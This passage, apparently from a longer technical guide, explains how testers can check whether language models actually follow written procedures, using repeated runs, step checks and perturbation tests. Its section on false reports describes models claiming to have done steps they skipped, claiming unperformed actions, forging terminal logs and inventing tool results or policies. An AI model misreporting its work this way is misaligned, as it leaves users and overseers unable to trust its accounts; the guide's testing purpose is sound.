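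Agents repeated the same types of action more consistently than they repeated the order. Part of this gap comes from the measures, since swapping two steps lowers only the order score. Rabanser and colleagues interpret the gap as a weakness in planning, but order hardly matters when, for example, a coding agent edits two unrelated files. They acknowledge that varying the steps can help an agent get around obstacles, but argue that it also makes it harder to audit whether the agent complied with the rules.

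The study's safety measure comes closer to measuring adherence. GPT-4o checked the τ-bench logs for broken rules, such as opening a customer's account without verifying their identity or refunding the wrong amount. It found no violation in 94% of GPT-5.5's tasks and 95% of GPT-5.2's, but in only 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Yet Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency was 0.76, not far below the others, largely because it failed so often that its outcomes usually matched. Outcome consistency alone would have given little warning that it was breaking the rules on most tasks. The study did not test whether violations were more common on tasks where a model's runs differed, which would have been more informative for the repeated-runs test than comparing whole models.

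Rabanser and colleagues argue that comparing trajectories would have flagged a real incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. That is true only if Operator usually asked for confirmation. If it had skipped that step in every run, its trajectories would have matched, and only a check for the confirmation step would have caught the problem.

### Which differences matter for a procedure

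General measures of similarity weight every step equally. Suppose the refund policy now has four steps: look up the order, look up the customer, check eligibility and issue the refund. Either lookup can come first, but the check has to come before the refund. The table compares a run that takes the steps in the listed order with four others.

| Other run | Action types | Action order | Procedure followed? |
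|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the customer before the order | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Looks up the order twice | 0.98 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Issues the refund before the check | 1.00 | 0.50 | No |
| Never checks eligibility | 0.86 | 0.75 | No |

Swapping the two lookups is harmless, but it gets the same scores as issuing a refund before the check. Skipping the check gets a better order score than swapping the lookups. A tester who set a threshold on action order could easily flag the wrong run.

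A missing required step always matters. A change of order matters if one step depends on another, as the refund depends on the check. An extra step matters if it has an effect, such as a second refund or a duplicate email, but reading the same record twice usually only slows the run.

Differences in wording or in the order of independent steps are usually harmless. Different search terms tend to be harmless if they lead to the same information, but in the Django repair described earlier, one run searched too narrowly and put its fix in the wrong place. Differences in other arguments matter whenever the procedure specifies their values. The most common violations that Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, which an agent can make even when it calls all the right tools in the right order.

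To account for these distinctions, the tester can remove the steps that are allowed to vary and then calculate similarity. If only the check and the refund remain in the example, both harmless runs score 1.00. The run without a check scores 0.50, and the run that refunds first scores 0. The two lookups are also required, so the tester confirms separately that each run includes them. The tester needs a similar rule for arguments, such as comparing the refund amount exactly and ignoring the wording of the message.

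Comparing runs is most useful before anyone has written a list of required steps. For example, if an eligibility check appears in seven of ten logs, the tester can start by reading the other three. Once there is a list, the tester can check every run against it directly, which also catches any step that all the runs skipped.

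## Finding out why the runs differ

A log can show whether a model followed a procedure when every step leaves a record, as a tool call does. Mental arithmetic and grading leave no such record, so the tester often has only a set of answers that don't match. The model may have guessed, made a mistake while following the procedure, or chosen between options the procedure allows. These causes tend to produce different patterns of answers, so the tester can often tell them apart with a few more runs.

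### The pattern each cause leaves

Slips usually leave one dominant answer with scattered errors around it. If a model has an independent chance e of making an error at each of n steps, the share of runs without any error is

(1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance that a run gets every step right is 82% for 20 steps and 38% for 95 steps. Wrong runs make errors in different places and rarely agree with each other, so even at 38% the correct answer would be the most common. Some errors are common enough that a few runs give the same wrong answer. In the earlier set of ten runs, which returned 40 seven times, 48 twice and 65 once, both runs that returned 48 could have calculated 13 − 8 as 6.

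The tester can check for this pattern by running shorter versions of the procedure. With a 1% slip rate per step, about 90% of runs should agree after 10 steps, 82% after 20 and 67% after 40. A model that guesses doesn't do the steps, so the number of steps need not affect how often its guesses match, though it can have an indirect effect because a longer series of multiplications has a wider range of plausible results. Guesses also tend to be plausible values, such as a round number, a typical value or a figure from the prompt.

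The two patterns look alike when slips are frequent. If the model slips on 5% of steps, only 36% of runs get through 20 steps without an error, and fewer than 1% get through 95. Ten runs of the 95-step version could easily return ten different answers, just as if the model were guessing. Cutting the procedure to ten steps should bring back a dominant answer, returned by about 60% of runs.

A permitted choice produces a few answers, each of which follows from a reasonable reading of the instructions. Suppose an expenses procedure requires a total "to the nearest pound" without specifying when to round. For receipts of £2.40, £3.40 and £4.40, a run that adds before rounding returns £10, and a run that rounds each receipt before adding returns £9. If the tester changes the instruction to "round only the total", every run should return £10. If the runs still differ, the wording was probably not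 the cause.

Real results can mix all of these. The model might follow the procedure in seven runs and guess in three, and the overall pattern would look much like slips.

### How execution breaks down in long procedures

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, the study by Panda and colleagues that supplied the five arithmetic steps, has the best data on how models fail at a written procedure. It tested 15 open-weight models on a total of 55,000 problems of 5 to 95 steps each. The models ranged in size from 1.5 billion parameters to about a trillion (Kimi K2.5). Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

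For the ten models that usually wrote out their work, Panda and colleagues also checked each step, counting it as correct if the model had applied the right operation to its own earlier results. This way, one early mistake didn't make every later step wrong. As the procedures grew longer, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. The most common first error was an arithmetic slip, but the share of first errors in which the model skipped a step, used the wrong numbers, or swapped the numbers rose from 22.5% to 36.3%.

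The slip formula doesn't fit the averages. An accuracy of 63% after five steps implies an error rate of about 9% per step, which would leave about 0.02% of the 95-step answers correct, but 20% were correct. One reason is that the averages combine very different cases. Two of the models scored close to zero at every length, and accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Many failures also weren't errors in a step, since 29% of the wrong results at 5 steps and 43% at 95 contained no answer that the scoring program could read. A tester should therefore estimate a slip rate for one model on one kind of task, and leave out the runs without a readable answer.

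The share of outputs that listed fewer steps than required also rose between the shortest and longest procedures, by 54 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 46 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but by only 3 points for gpt-oss-120b. These figures are based on labels such as "Step 4", but some models calculated steps without labelling them, and others copied out the procedure without calculating anything. Only 37% of the outputs with the right number of labels had every step correct. Gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer without showing any steps, and in those cases readers can't tell from the text whether it did them.

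Panda and colleagues ran each problem once, at temperature 0, and did not test commercial frontier models. They measured correctness and adherence but not variance, so their study can't show whether the models that skipped steps would also have produced different outputs from run to run. Running each problem ten times would be a good way to find out, because a program can check every step the models write.

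### Scoring the path as well as the answer

Seven of the models in that study gave the right final answer despite a wrong intermediate step in 12–20% of examples. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on school maths problems with checkable steps. Invalid reasoning accompanied 0.5% of the model's correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. A correct answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning when the procedure is longer, so a tester who wants to separate slips from guesses has to check the steps too.

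In *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, Kanagawa (2026) scored both. He took the procedure from an industrial controller he had programmed in the 1980s. The procedure places measurements in overlapping categories, each with a grade between 0 and 1, looks up a correction in a table, and stops once it has a confident enough result. If two categories tie, it averages them. A run passed only if it took the right path and every intermediate value was correct.

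Six models each attempted four cases, and 15 of the 24 attempts passed. The failures show why the path matters:

- Gemini Think chose the right category but read row 22 of a table instead of row 21. This looks like a slip.
- Copilot Think Deeper found two tied categories, then used only one of them and returned 18 instead of 15. It had the information it needed and skipped the averaging step.
- Copilot Smart found the correct result in one case but carried on past the point where the procedure told it to stop. A check for the correct result alone would have passed this run.

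In a second trial, the free version of ChatGPT failed at the same step as before, again using a category with a grade of 0. This time it wrote the grade as 0 and then treated it as 1. Repeating that case would have produced the same failure twice, so a check for differences between runs would have missed it.

Kanagawa's scoring method is more useful than the ranking. Twenty-four attempts at one procedure can't support the conclusion that the failures are built into the way language models work and that more trials wouldn't change this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four cases. Its perfect score isn't strong evidence either, since four passes out of four are consistent with a true pass rate as low as 40%.

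### Four follow-up tests

When the model doesn't show its steps, or may not have followed the steps it wrote, the tester can vary something and see how the answers change. The table shows what to expect from each cause.

| Test | Guess | Slip | Permitted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an immediate answer | The answers are spread as before | The spread changes | The spread usually changes |
| Fix the written steps and rerun the rest | The answer may keep varying | The answer settles once the fixed part covers the unreliable step | The answer settles once the fixed part covers the choice |
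| Change an input that matters | The answer moves by the wrong amount, or stays put | Most runs move by the right amount | Each permitted answer moves by its own right amount |
| Change something irrelevant | The answer may move | The main answer stays put | The same options remain |

### Asking for an immediate answer

As in the second control task, the tester tells the model to answer immediately, but this time on the real input. If these answers have the same distribution as the original ones, the procedure probably didn't affect the answers.

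*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) found that, on questions such as how to get to a car wash, an open-weight model chose the wrong answer about as often with its thinking mode on as with it off. In one response, the model reasoned at length and then recommended walking, without ever settling how the car would get there. This finding concerns correctness, since there was no written procedure, but it shows that long and tidy reasoning can leave an answer unchanged.

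At first, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 31 responses before they reached an answer, and thinking seemed to reduce the error rate. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, all 210 responses finished and the apparent benefit disappeared. A tester comparing the two conditions should check that missing answers aren't causing the difference.

Small samples can also mislead. Suppose ten runs with the procedure give seven approvals and three queries, and ten without it give six and four. The approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, but two sets of ten runs from the same distribution would differ by at least that much about four times in five. The tester would need about 90 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true approval rate of 70% from one of 50%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A match between two small sets of runs is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the procedure.

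Total scores are a poor substitute for comparing answers input by input, because two conditions can have the same accuracy while failing on different problems. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) found that cutting off the second half of the written reasoning made no significant difference to four models' accuracy on two sets of programming problems. This suggests that the second half contributed little to correctness, but it doesn't show that the first half was unnecessary or that the models failed on the same problems with and without the cut.

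The test doesn't work on easy tasks, where the reply reveals least about how the model produced it. A model can multiply 5 by 8 immediately, so it would return 40 with or without the five arithmetic steps, even if it followed them when they were included. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) makes a similar point about people who use trivial sums to check whether a chatbot really runs code. The inputs should be hard enough that immediate answers are often wrong.

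*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a strict way to stop open-weight models from working through the problem anyway. The experiment interrupts a written calculation after each sentence or arithmetic step, adds a cue for the final answer, and allows only 16 tokens for the reply. It excludes any reply that resumes the calculation. It measures whether the model can already give the right answer at that point, and whether the answer stays right at every later point. The second measure is useful because an answer that is right at one point and wrong at a later one could be a lucky guess.

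A difference between the conditions doesn't prove adherence. Any extra reasoning can change an answer, including reasoning that ignores the procedure.

### Fixing the written steps

The tester can instead leave the procedure in place, keep the intermediate results from one run, and have the model complete the rest several times. If those results determine the answer, the answer should stop varying.

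Suppose a procedure for counting carbohydrate is to estimate the weight of the rice in a photograph and multiply it by 28 g per 100 g. A model estimates 200 g of rice in half its runs and 300 g in the other half. If it multiplies correctly, it answers 56 g and 84 g equally often. Another model writes down the same weights but then picks 56 g or 84 g at random. Both models' answers have a variance of 196, so we can't distinguish the models by the variance across ordinary repeated runs.

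If the tester fixes the weight at 200 g, the first model always answers 56 g, while the second still switches between 56 g and 84 g. The *law of total variance* describes the difference. If Y is the answer and S is the set of written intermediate results,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

E[Var(Y | S)] is the average variance that remains among runs with the same written results. Var(E[Y | S]) is the variance of the average answer across different sets of written results. For the model that multiplies, the remaining variance is 0 and all 196 comes from the different weights. For the model that picks at random, all of the variance remains and none comes from the weights.

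To estimate both parts, the tester can save the intermediate results from ten runs and complete each one five times. The variance within each group of five, averaged over the ten groups, estimates the remaining variance. The group averages will differ a little even if the written results have no influence, because each average comes from only five completions. For the model that picks at random, the variance of these averages would be about 196/5, or 39. The tester has to subtract this amount from the variance of the group averages before attributing the rest to the written results. When the answers are labels, entropy can be split in a similar way.

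The tester can locate the problem by changing how many steps are held fixed. If the answer still varies with the first three steps fixed but settles with the first four fixed, most of the variation comes from step 4. The tester can then read the instruction for that step. If it has two possible meanings, the model may have made a permitted choice. If it's a simple subtraction, a slip is the more likely explanation.

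#### What happens when researchers cut and regenerate reasoning

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers cut each piece of reasoning after 75% of its tokens, had the model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the same answer. The table shows how often the two answers matched on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems, and AIME 2025, a maths competition.

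| Model | Science, right answers | Science, wrong answers | Maths, right answers | Maths, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 22% | 96% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55% | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 51% | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45% | 38% | 70% | 43% |
| Ministral3-14B | 56% | 26% | 77% | 26% |

Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in every case, and also on the study's two other maths competitions. The method predicted correctness best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set, although its AUROC was typically only about 0.7.

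The wrong answers are more useful for diagnosing a procedure. Most of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong maths answers stayed the same when it regenerated the text after the cut, so the error was often already in the part that was kept. Its wrong science answers usually changed. Iwase and colleagues suggest that maths errors may be consistent miscalculations and that science errors may come from gaps in knowledge. That would roughly match the distinction between slips and guesses, but they present it as a hypothesis and didn't check the steps. The models also had no set procedure to follow. A cut at 75% of the tokens can fall in the middle of a calculation, so someone testing a procedure should cut after a named step instead.

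*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) gives more evidence that variation comes from the reasoning rather than the final choice. Bahuguna sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. When a run's answer differed from the model's most common one, the median odds favoring it over the nearest alternative were still more than 700 million to one. The text before the answer had practically fixed which letter the model would write. In the equation's terms, nearly all the variance seems to come from differences between pieces of reasoning. Bahuguna notes that this is an inference, because he didn't observe when the model settled on its answer, and the result covers only one small model.

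This near-certainty also means that a guess can pass the test. If a model invents a weight for the rice and then multiplies it correctly, fixing that weight would make the answer stop varying, even though the model never looked properly at the photograph. The test can detect when an answer doesn't depend on the written steps, but not when the steps themselves aren't based on the task.

#### Where to make the cut

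The fixed part mustn't contain the final answer, or the model may just copy it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a model's reasoning with a wrong one taken from an irrelevant paragraph. Across four sizes of Qwen3, 40–64% of previously correct answers then became wrong. In 28–42% of the edited cases, the model gave the inserted answer even though all the evidence was still in the prompt.

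Cutting too late causes a related problem. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), there is often a point in the reasoning after which the answer no longer changes. Altering numbers in the text after that point had little effect on the final answer, even though the model often challenged or rechecked its answer there. A "check your work" step at the end of a procedure could have just as little effect, so the tester should plant a mistake in the earlier steps, hold those steps constant across runs, and see whether the check ever corrects it.

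One new ending per cut is enough to compare averages over hundreds of problems, as Iwase and colleagues did, but it is weak evidence about a single input. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites earlier work showing that much of the apparent change from one token to the next in these experiments is sampling noise. If the agreement share drops from four in five to three in five when the cut moves back a step, the tester should repeat the measurement before attributing the drop to that step.

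If a commercial model hides its reasoning, the tester can only paste the intermediate results into a new prompt. This version of the test is less reliable because the model may treat results it is given differently from results it produced itself.

### Changing an input that matters

A procedure determines how much its output should change when an input changes. If the rice weighs 400 g instead of 200 g, the carbohydrate should rise by exactly 56 g. If a shop accepts returns within 30 days, moving the purchase date from 29 to 31 days ago should turn an approval into a refusal. An answer that stays the same suggests the model isn't using the input. Street's comparison of three insulin users was an accidental version of this test. Gemini's recommendations hardly changed when the glucose readings did.

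The size of the change matters more than the direction. A model that guesses from a photograph will probably give a higher figure for a bigger portion, but it's unlikely to add the right amount across several portions. The tester should make the predicted change large compared with the run-to-run variation. If the standard deviation is 14 g and each version has ten runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 6 g. A predicted change of 56 g would be obvious, but one of 5 g would be hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation.

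This test can't detect a shortcut that always gives the same result as the procedure. In the five-step arithmetic task, changing x from 5 to 6 would change the output from 40 to 48 whether the model followed the steps or just multiplied x by y. To catch the shortcut, the tester has to change a step instead. If the fourth step subtracts 3 instead of y, the correct output for x = 5 and y = 8 becomes 80, but a model that still multiplies the inputs returns 40. Panda and colleagues generated their procedures at random, which makes a memorised shortcut much less likely.

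Each changed version needs a fresh conversation. If the old reasoning is still in the prompt, the model may copy its conclusion, as Qwen3 often did when its reasoning conflicted with the evidence. The answer would then stay the same even if the model had used the input properly the first time.

A wrong result after a change can also be an ordinary mistake, so one failure proves little. The tester should look at the most common answer for each version. If that answer changes as predicted and only a few runs differ from it, the model is probably following the procedure with occasional errors.

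### Changing something that shouldn't matter

Changing an irrelevant detail should not affect the answer. The order of receipts doesn't affect their total, and a customer's name doesn't affect whether a purchase is within 30 days. If such a change alters the answers by more than they already vary from run to run, something outside the procedure is influencing them.

Wang and colleagues' *JMIR Diabetes* study of paired meal photographs, described earlier, is a test of this kind. Ten pairs differed only in camera angle, and the other ten only in the arrangement of the dishes. GPT-4o's estimates changed more when the dishes moved than when the camera did, while GPT-5.1's changed by similar amounts in both cases. The researchers suggest that the newer model may be reacting to finer visual details, which helps it notice food but also makes it respond to differences that don't matter.

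Separating the effect of the picture from run-to-run variance takes many runs of each photograph. If the standard deviation were 10 g for each photograph, averages of five runs would typically differ by about 6 g even if the angle had no effect. With the 60 runs per photograph that Wang and colleagues used, the typical difference would be under 2 g.

The results measure stability, not correctness or adherence. It's also hard to know whether a change to a photograph is irrelevant, since a different angle can reveal food that was hidden behind a bowl. Text is easier to control because reversing a list of receipts, for example, changes only their order, provided no instruction refers to the "first" receipt.

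Wang and colleagues propose making several requests with the same photograph to average out run-to-run variation, but reducing the effect of the picture requires several photographs.

Passing this test is weak evidence on its own, because a model that approves every claim without reading it would give the same answer whatever order the receipts were in. That model would fail if the tester changed an amount so that the claim should be refused, so it makes sense to run both tests.

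### When a model reports steps it didn't take

The simplest follow-up is to ask the model whether it followed the procedure, but its answer can be false. Halstead and Westover, in an undated post, gave OpenAI's o3-mini a short program for finding the prime factors of 6,340,427. They told it to carry out the program exactly as written and then report whether it had skipped any steps. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so a faithful run would have tried every divisor from 2 to 1,861. The model instead checked some possibilities, decided the number was prime, and frequently said it had skipped nothing.

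Rerunning the same prompt would not have exposed this, because o3-mini called the number prime in almost every case. Most large numbers that pass a few quick checks are plausible primes, so a model that is guessing will usually answer "prime".

Halstead and Westover also sampled 30 replies from each of two older models, o1 and o1-preview. When the prompt gave no hint about the answer, o1 falsely claimed in all 30 replies to have followed the instructions. O1-preview made the same false claim in 15 replies and admitted skipping steps in three. The other 12 replies made no clear claim or never arrived. The variation in o1-preview's reports could have prompted a tester to look more closely, but o1's false reports showed no variation.

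When the researchers removed an irrelevant comment implying that the number was prime, o3-mini's answers stayed much the same, but it made far fewer false claims about its work. With or without the comment, o1 often made false claims. Replacing the number with another product of two large primes would be a better test, because the program should then print different factors, and a model that still answers "prime" hasn't carried out the program.

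These models are old, but false reports of work have continued. According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a case in which the model updated a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a review of incidents with coding assistants, counts 86 cases of claimed actions or investigations with no evidence that the agent had performed them. In one, an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised change. Another 53 cases involved forged evidence, such as fake terminal logs. The log therefore has to come from the software that runs the tools, because a log the model writes may be part of the false report.

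#### When reruns would help

Whether reruns expose an invented result depends on how easy the result is to guess. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which a tool always returned unusable data. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value the data couldn't support or declined while citing an invented policy or limit. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but as high as 45.3% when it reported success and returned something unusable, such as an empty, corrupted or outdated value.

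If the account balance is missing and the model invents one, the figure will probably change from run to run. If the tool returns an outdated balance, every run may repeat it as if it were current, and comparing the runs would not reveal the error. Sethi and colleagues found that the best defence was giving the model a named way to report failure, which a written procedure could include as an option.

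Sometimes the software causes the false report. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong results from 13 models and found that the share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. In 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which a commercial model received no tool result, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. Rerunning the task in the same software could produce the same fault every time. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% through its built-in tool interface, so trying a second interface would have revealed more than doing ten more runs with the first.

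A tester can make invented work easier to detect by including a step whose result is hard to guess. One of Halstead and Westover's other prompts asks the model to run a program that keeps doubling a number, taking the remainder after division by 10,007 each time, until it reaches 3. The answer is the number of doublings, which could be any of thousands of values. Guesses would probably scatter, unlike the repeated claim that 6,340,427 is prime. The tester can also run the program and compare its result with the model's answer, which would usually expose a guess even if the model had been run only once.

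## When runs agree although the procedure was not followed

A model that repeats the same guess in every run looks as consistent to the tester as one that carries out the procedure each time. o3-mini did this in the earlier example, where it kept calling 6,340,427 prime.

Most research on misleading agreement studies *self-consistent errors*, which are wrong answers that a model repeats in every sampled run. A model can also skip the procedure and still give the same right answer in every run. These studies would count that as a success because they concern correctness.

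### Why a skipped procedure can give stable output

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 14 days, and a customer wants to return a kettle after 20. Many shops allow 30 days. A model that relies on this memorised figure instead of the shop's policy will approve the refund on every run, because neither the figure nor the order record changes between runs.

Shortcuts also make runs agree, as when the model multiplies x by y in the five-step arithmetic task. If the task is to pick from a lettered list, the model may favour a certain letter when no option stands out, so ten runs with the options in the same order can all give B.

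A repeated misreading is harder to spot. For example, the model may carefully count the 14 days from the order date in every run, although they start at delivery. The log would still show all the expected tool calls in the right order.

Training can also narrow the range of outputs. In Ansari's work, instruction tuning narrowed the range of "random" numbers that gemma-3-4b produced. A model can therefore become more consistent without getting better at following the instruction.

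Extra runs help detect only guesses that vary between runs. Suppose a model skips the procedure on 20% of inputs. On half of those inputs it gives the same answer every time, and on the other half it picks evenly from ten answers. When it follows the procedure, it makes no mistakes. If three runs agree, the probability that it skipped the procedure falls from 20% to 11.2%. If ten runs agree, it falls to 11.1%. The seven extra runs add little because three runs already reveal nearly all the varying guesses, and the remaining guesses agree however many runs there are.

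### How repeated errors defeat semantic entropy

Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors find self-consistent errors, where all 15 samples for a question are wrong and mean the same as the model's most likely response. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy (the spread of the answers over different meanings) had an AUROC of 0.88 on scattered errors but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

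The second figure follows largely from the definition. A repeated error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so entropy can rank it level with a right answer but never as more likely to be wrong. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.46 implies that about 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy.

Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors did not become rarer in larger models. If a larger model makes fewer scattered errors, repeated errors make up a larger share of the remainder.

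Estimates of how often wrong answers agree across runs vary widely with the model, the questions and the definition of agreement. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) ran Llama 3 8B ten times on reading-comprehension questions and found that its outputs were identical for about 12% of its wrong answers. Counting wrong answers that kept the same meaning in different words would raise that figure.

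When runs agree, a tester usually wants to know how often the shared answer is wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rate approaches 50% in some sets of questions.

### An audit of 265,000 answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured this with data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They drew 50 answers per question from three models in the GPT-4.1 family at temperature 1. The questions came from AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The table shows the GPQA results.

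| Model | Average agreement share | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed most from run to run, but they were no more accurate than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. A tester who trusted GPT-4.1's answers whenever 80% of the runs agreed would have accepted almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness for every model and set of questions, but only at 0.20 to 0.59.

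The step-by-step prompt is the closest thing to a procedure in this audit. The participants who compared the two prompts found that it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. However, the prompt didn't specify which steps to take, and the audit didn't check the model's reasoning.

Many of the errors recurred even though each participant wrote their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them. An average of only 2.5 participants tried each question with each model, so "everyone" often means two or three people. A few of the questions may also have wrong answer keys.

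The participants did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions, using 48 questions with 20 answers each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82) but the same accuracy. A small check on newer models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

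#### Shuffling the options

Ding ran 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders, 50 times each, to find out how much of the agreement came from the position of the options. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, the confidence intervals overlap, so the drops could be partly chance. A preference for certain letters wouldn't fully explain them, because Ding chose 12 questions for each correct letter, so a model that favours B should lose about as much accuracy in one order as in another.

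GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content however the options were ordered for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was listed there. Repeating a question in one fixed order would have hidden much of this instability.

The tester can easily catch a model that always chooses B by shuffling the options before each run and comparing the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. The model's choices will then vary among the four contents, so its agreement share will drop from 1 to about a quarter over many runs. This doesn't work when the procedure depends on the order of the options, as with a rule to choose the first option that applies.

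#### Why the wrong runs agree

Wrong runs could match for two reasons. A question might have one especially likely wrong answer, which runs reach independently, or something shared by samples drawn together, such as the participant's prompt, might make them agree. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, separated these using Ding's data. They used other participants' samples to estimate how likely each wrong answer to a question was, then simulated independent draws from those estimates. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA but only 59–78% on AIME.

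In their own experiment with five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both sets. Unlike the course participants, they used one fixed protocol, so the difference could come from the protocol as much as from the models. A stable favourite answer still explains most of the agreement on the science questions, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers that answer. The cause could be a misconception learned in training or a trap in the question.

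### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

Current models usually reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects the reliability of the repeated-runs test. The study used two sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off, because comparing a model with itself removes differences in size and training. It covered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight runs each, and collected 74,944 answers. Half came from the on-off comparison and the rest from other models.

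The main measure was the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong answers and n_a of them give the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose three of eight runs are right, and four of the five wrong ones give the same answer. Those four contribute 4 × 3 = 12, and the fifth contributes 0. Dividing by 5 × 4 = 20 gives an index of 0.6. The index would be 1 if all five wrong answers matched and 0 if they all differed.

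| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The first three are maths benchmarks with open-ended answers, and the other two are multiple choice. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. Several of the differences are too uncertain to mean much individually, so the evidence is that they are all in the same direction. A preference for certain option positions can't easily explain the increase, because the prompt and the model's parameters stayed the same.

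Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong might be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems, and the other nine all showed a difference in the same direction.

#### What this does to voting and to detection

A majority vote can fail only on problems where fewer than half of the answers are right. Reasoning cut the share of such problems from 37% to 14% on average, a 2.7-fold reduction. The reduction ranged from 1.4-fold on GPQA with the 8B model to 6.5-fold on AMC with the 32B model.

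Reasoning leaves fewer problems on which a vote can go wrong, but the errors on those problems are more concentrated. These effects roughly cancel for voting. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers gave both reasoning and non-reasoning models about a quarter of the accuracy gain available to them.

A tester needs to catch the errors that remain with reasoning on, even if there are fewer of them, and agreement between runs was slightly worse at flagging them. With the 8B model, agreement's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other benchmarks. The 32B model showed the same pattern. Althoubi does not claim the same for comparisons between different models, where reasoning models did very slightly better on average.

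These results concern correctness, since the problems did not prescribe a method. No experiment here tested whether reasoning also makes runs more alike when the model skips a procedure, though this seems plausible if its reasoning keeps leading to the same shortcut.

### Does longer reasoning make errors less consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to have found the reverse. They split a model's error into two parts:

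Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from that average. They call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*:

error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right output is 40. If every run returns 48, the mean squared error is 64 and all of it is bias, so the error-incoherence is 0. If half the runs return 32 and half return 48, the mean squared error is still 64, but the average is exactly 40, so all of the error is variance and the error-incoherence is 1. Comparing repeated runs would reveal a problem in the second case but not in the first.

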